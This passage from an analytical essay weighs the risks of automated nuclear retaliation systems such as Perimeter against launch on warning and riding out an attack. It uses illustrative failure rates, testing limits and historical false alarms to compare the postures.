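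The 5-point reduction in the chance of attack in the main example could be an average. It would result if one in ten tempted attackers believed a decapitation strike would work, and automation made those attackers 50 points less likely to strike but had no effect on the others.

A false launch may be worse than a successful decapitation attack. It would devastate the country it hit and probably bring retaliation on the country that fired, whereas the decapitation attack might devastate only one country. If a false launch is twice as bad, every break-even rate in the table halves. The calculation also leaves out attacks that the machine fails to deter. After some of these, it would retaliate even though survivors would have decided that more killing was pointless.

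A defender of automation can fairly reply that leaders would switch the machine on only in a crisis. If they used it for one month every ten years, a limit of one false launch in 10,000 years would allow one in every 1,000 months of use. But explosions, lost communications and sabotage are most likely during a crisis, so this limit may not be easier to meet.

The benefit should also be measured against the best alternative. If officers with delegated authority could provide 4 of the 5 points, the machine would add only 1 point, and the break-even rate would fall to one in 50,000 years.

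### Why no test could establish the rate

If a system runs for n years without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a machine causes fewer than one false launch in 10,000 years, its owners would have to run it for about 30,000 years without one. Neither the United States nor Russia fired by mistake in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but when Barrett and colleagues applied the same kind of test to that record, they could rule out only rates above 8 per cent a year.

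Engineers could instead run 1,000 copies of the machine for 30 years, with the missiles disconnected. This would reveal random faults in the hardware, but all the copies would be exposed to the same 30 years of history. If those years included no nuclear accident, terrorist bomb or war, engineers would learn almost nothing about how the machine would respond to such an event. Simulated crises would help, but only with situations that somebody had thought to simulate. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program follows its rules, but they can't prove that the rules will distinguish every accident from an attack.

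Another method is to measure each part's failure rate and multiply the rates. Suppose the sensors wrongly report an explosion once in 50 years, and contact with the leaders is down 0.1 per cent of the time. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 50,000 years, well below the break-even rate of one in 10,000. But if just one false report in 100 comes from a fault that also cuts the leaders' links, as a power cut might, they coincide about once in 4,500 years. The machine then fails the standard, and testing the parts separately would not reveal the shared fault.

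Engineers also cannot always reproduce a fault. NORAD's commander admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure of November 1979. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July 1980 that the suspected chip would not fail again when tested. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events had still not stopped after several years of repairs.

The benefits of automation are no easier to measure. Nobody can observe how often an enemy seriously considers attacking, or how much automation would reduce the chance of an attack. A government would be weighing a guess about deterrence against a guess about accidents, and it could not learn that either was wrong until a war started.

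### Riding out, launch on warning and automation

Whether automation looks dangerous depends on what it replaces. A country could ride out an attack and let a surviving leader or officer decide, let a leader fire on warning, or ride out the attack and let a machine fire if contact is lost. Three more sets of invented figures make the comparison easier:

- A serious false warning reaches the leader once in 20 years. A leader with a policy of launch on warning fires by mistake one time in 100. A leader who plans to ride out attacks does not fire.
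- An accidental or terrorist explosion happens once in 250 years while leaders are still in contact. They mistake it for an enemy attack and retaliate one time in 100.
- An explosion, or a convincing false report of one, coincides with a loss of contact once in 5,000 years. The machine always fires, while an officer with delegated authority fires one time in 10.

| Posture | Rate of false launch |
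|---|---|
| Riding out, human decision | About 1 in 17,000 years |
| Automation after impact | About 1 in 4,200 years |
| Launch on warning, human decision | About 1 in 1,800 years |
| Launch on warning plus automation | About 1 in 1,350 years |

On these figures, a country that replaced launch on warning with automated retaliation would cut its risk of a false launch by more than half. The argument that Perimeter reduced haste is right to that extent. But riding out an attack and leaving the decision to retaliate to a person would cut the risk by nearly 90 per cent, because it removes the pressure to fire on a warning and keeps someone involved who can question the evidence.

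The figure for launch on warning may understate the risk. If the two countries shared Barrett and colleagues' median risk equally, each would fire on a false warning about once in 220 years, not once in 2,000. In their model, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year if both countries secretly took their forces off alert half the time. The same reasoning suggests that a firm policy of riding out attacks would remove most of the risk they modelled.

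An officer's advantage over a machine depends on the one-in-ten figure. An officer who fired every time contact was lost after an explosion would be no safer than the machine. A 1961 incident gives some reason to expect more restraint. Strategic Air Command lost all contact with its radar stations during the Berlin crisis, and its officers used a bomber's radio to find out what had happened. But there had been no explosion that night, and an officer who had just received a report of one might be quicker to believe the worst.

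The last row of the table is the worst arrangement, because a country that keeps both automated retaliation and launch on warning runs the risks of both. Automation can make a country safer than launch on warning does only if its leaders stop planning to fire on warning. Russia may be running both risks, since its doctrine allows launch on warning and it probably still has Perimeter.
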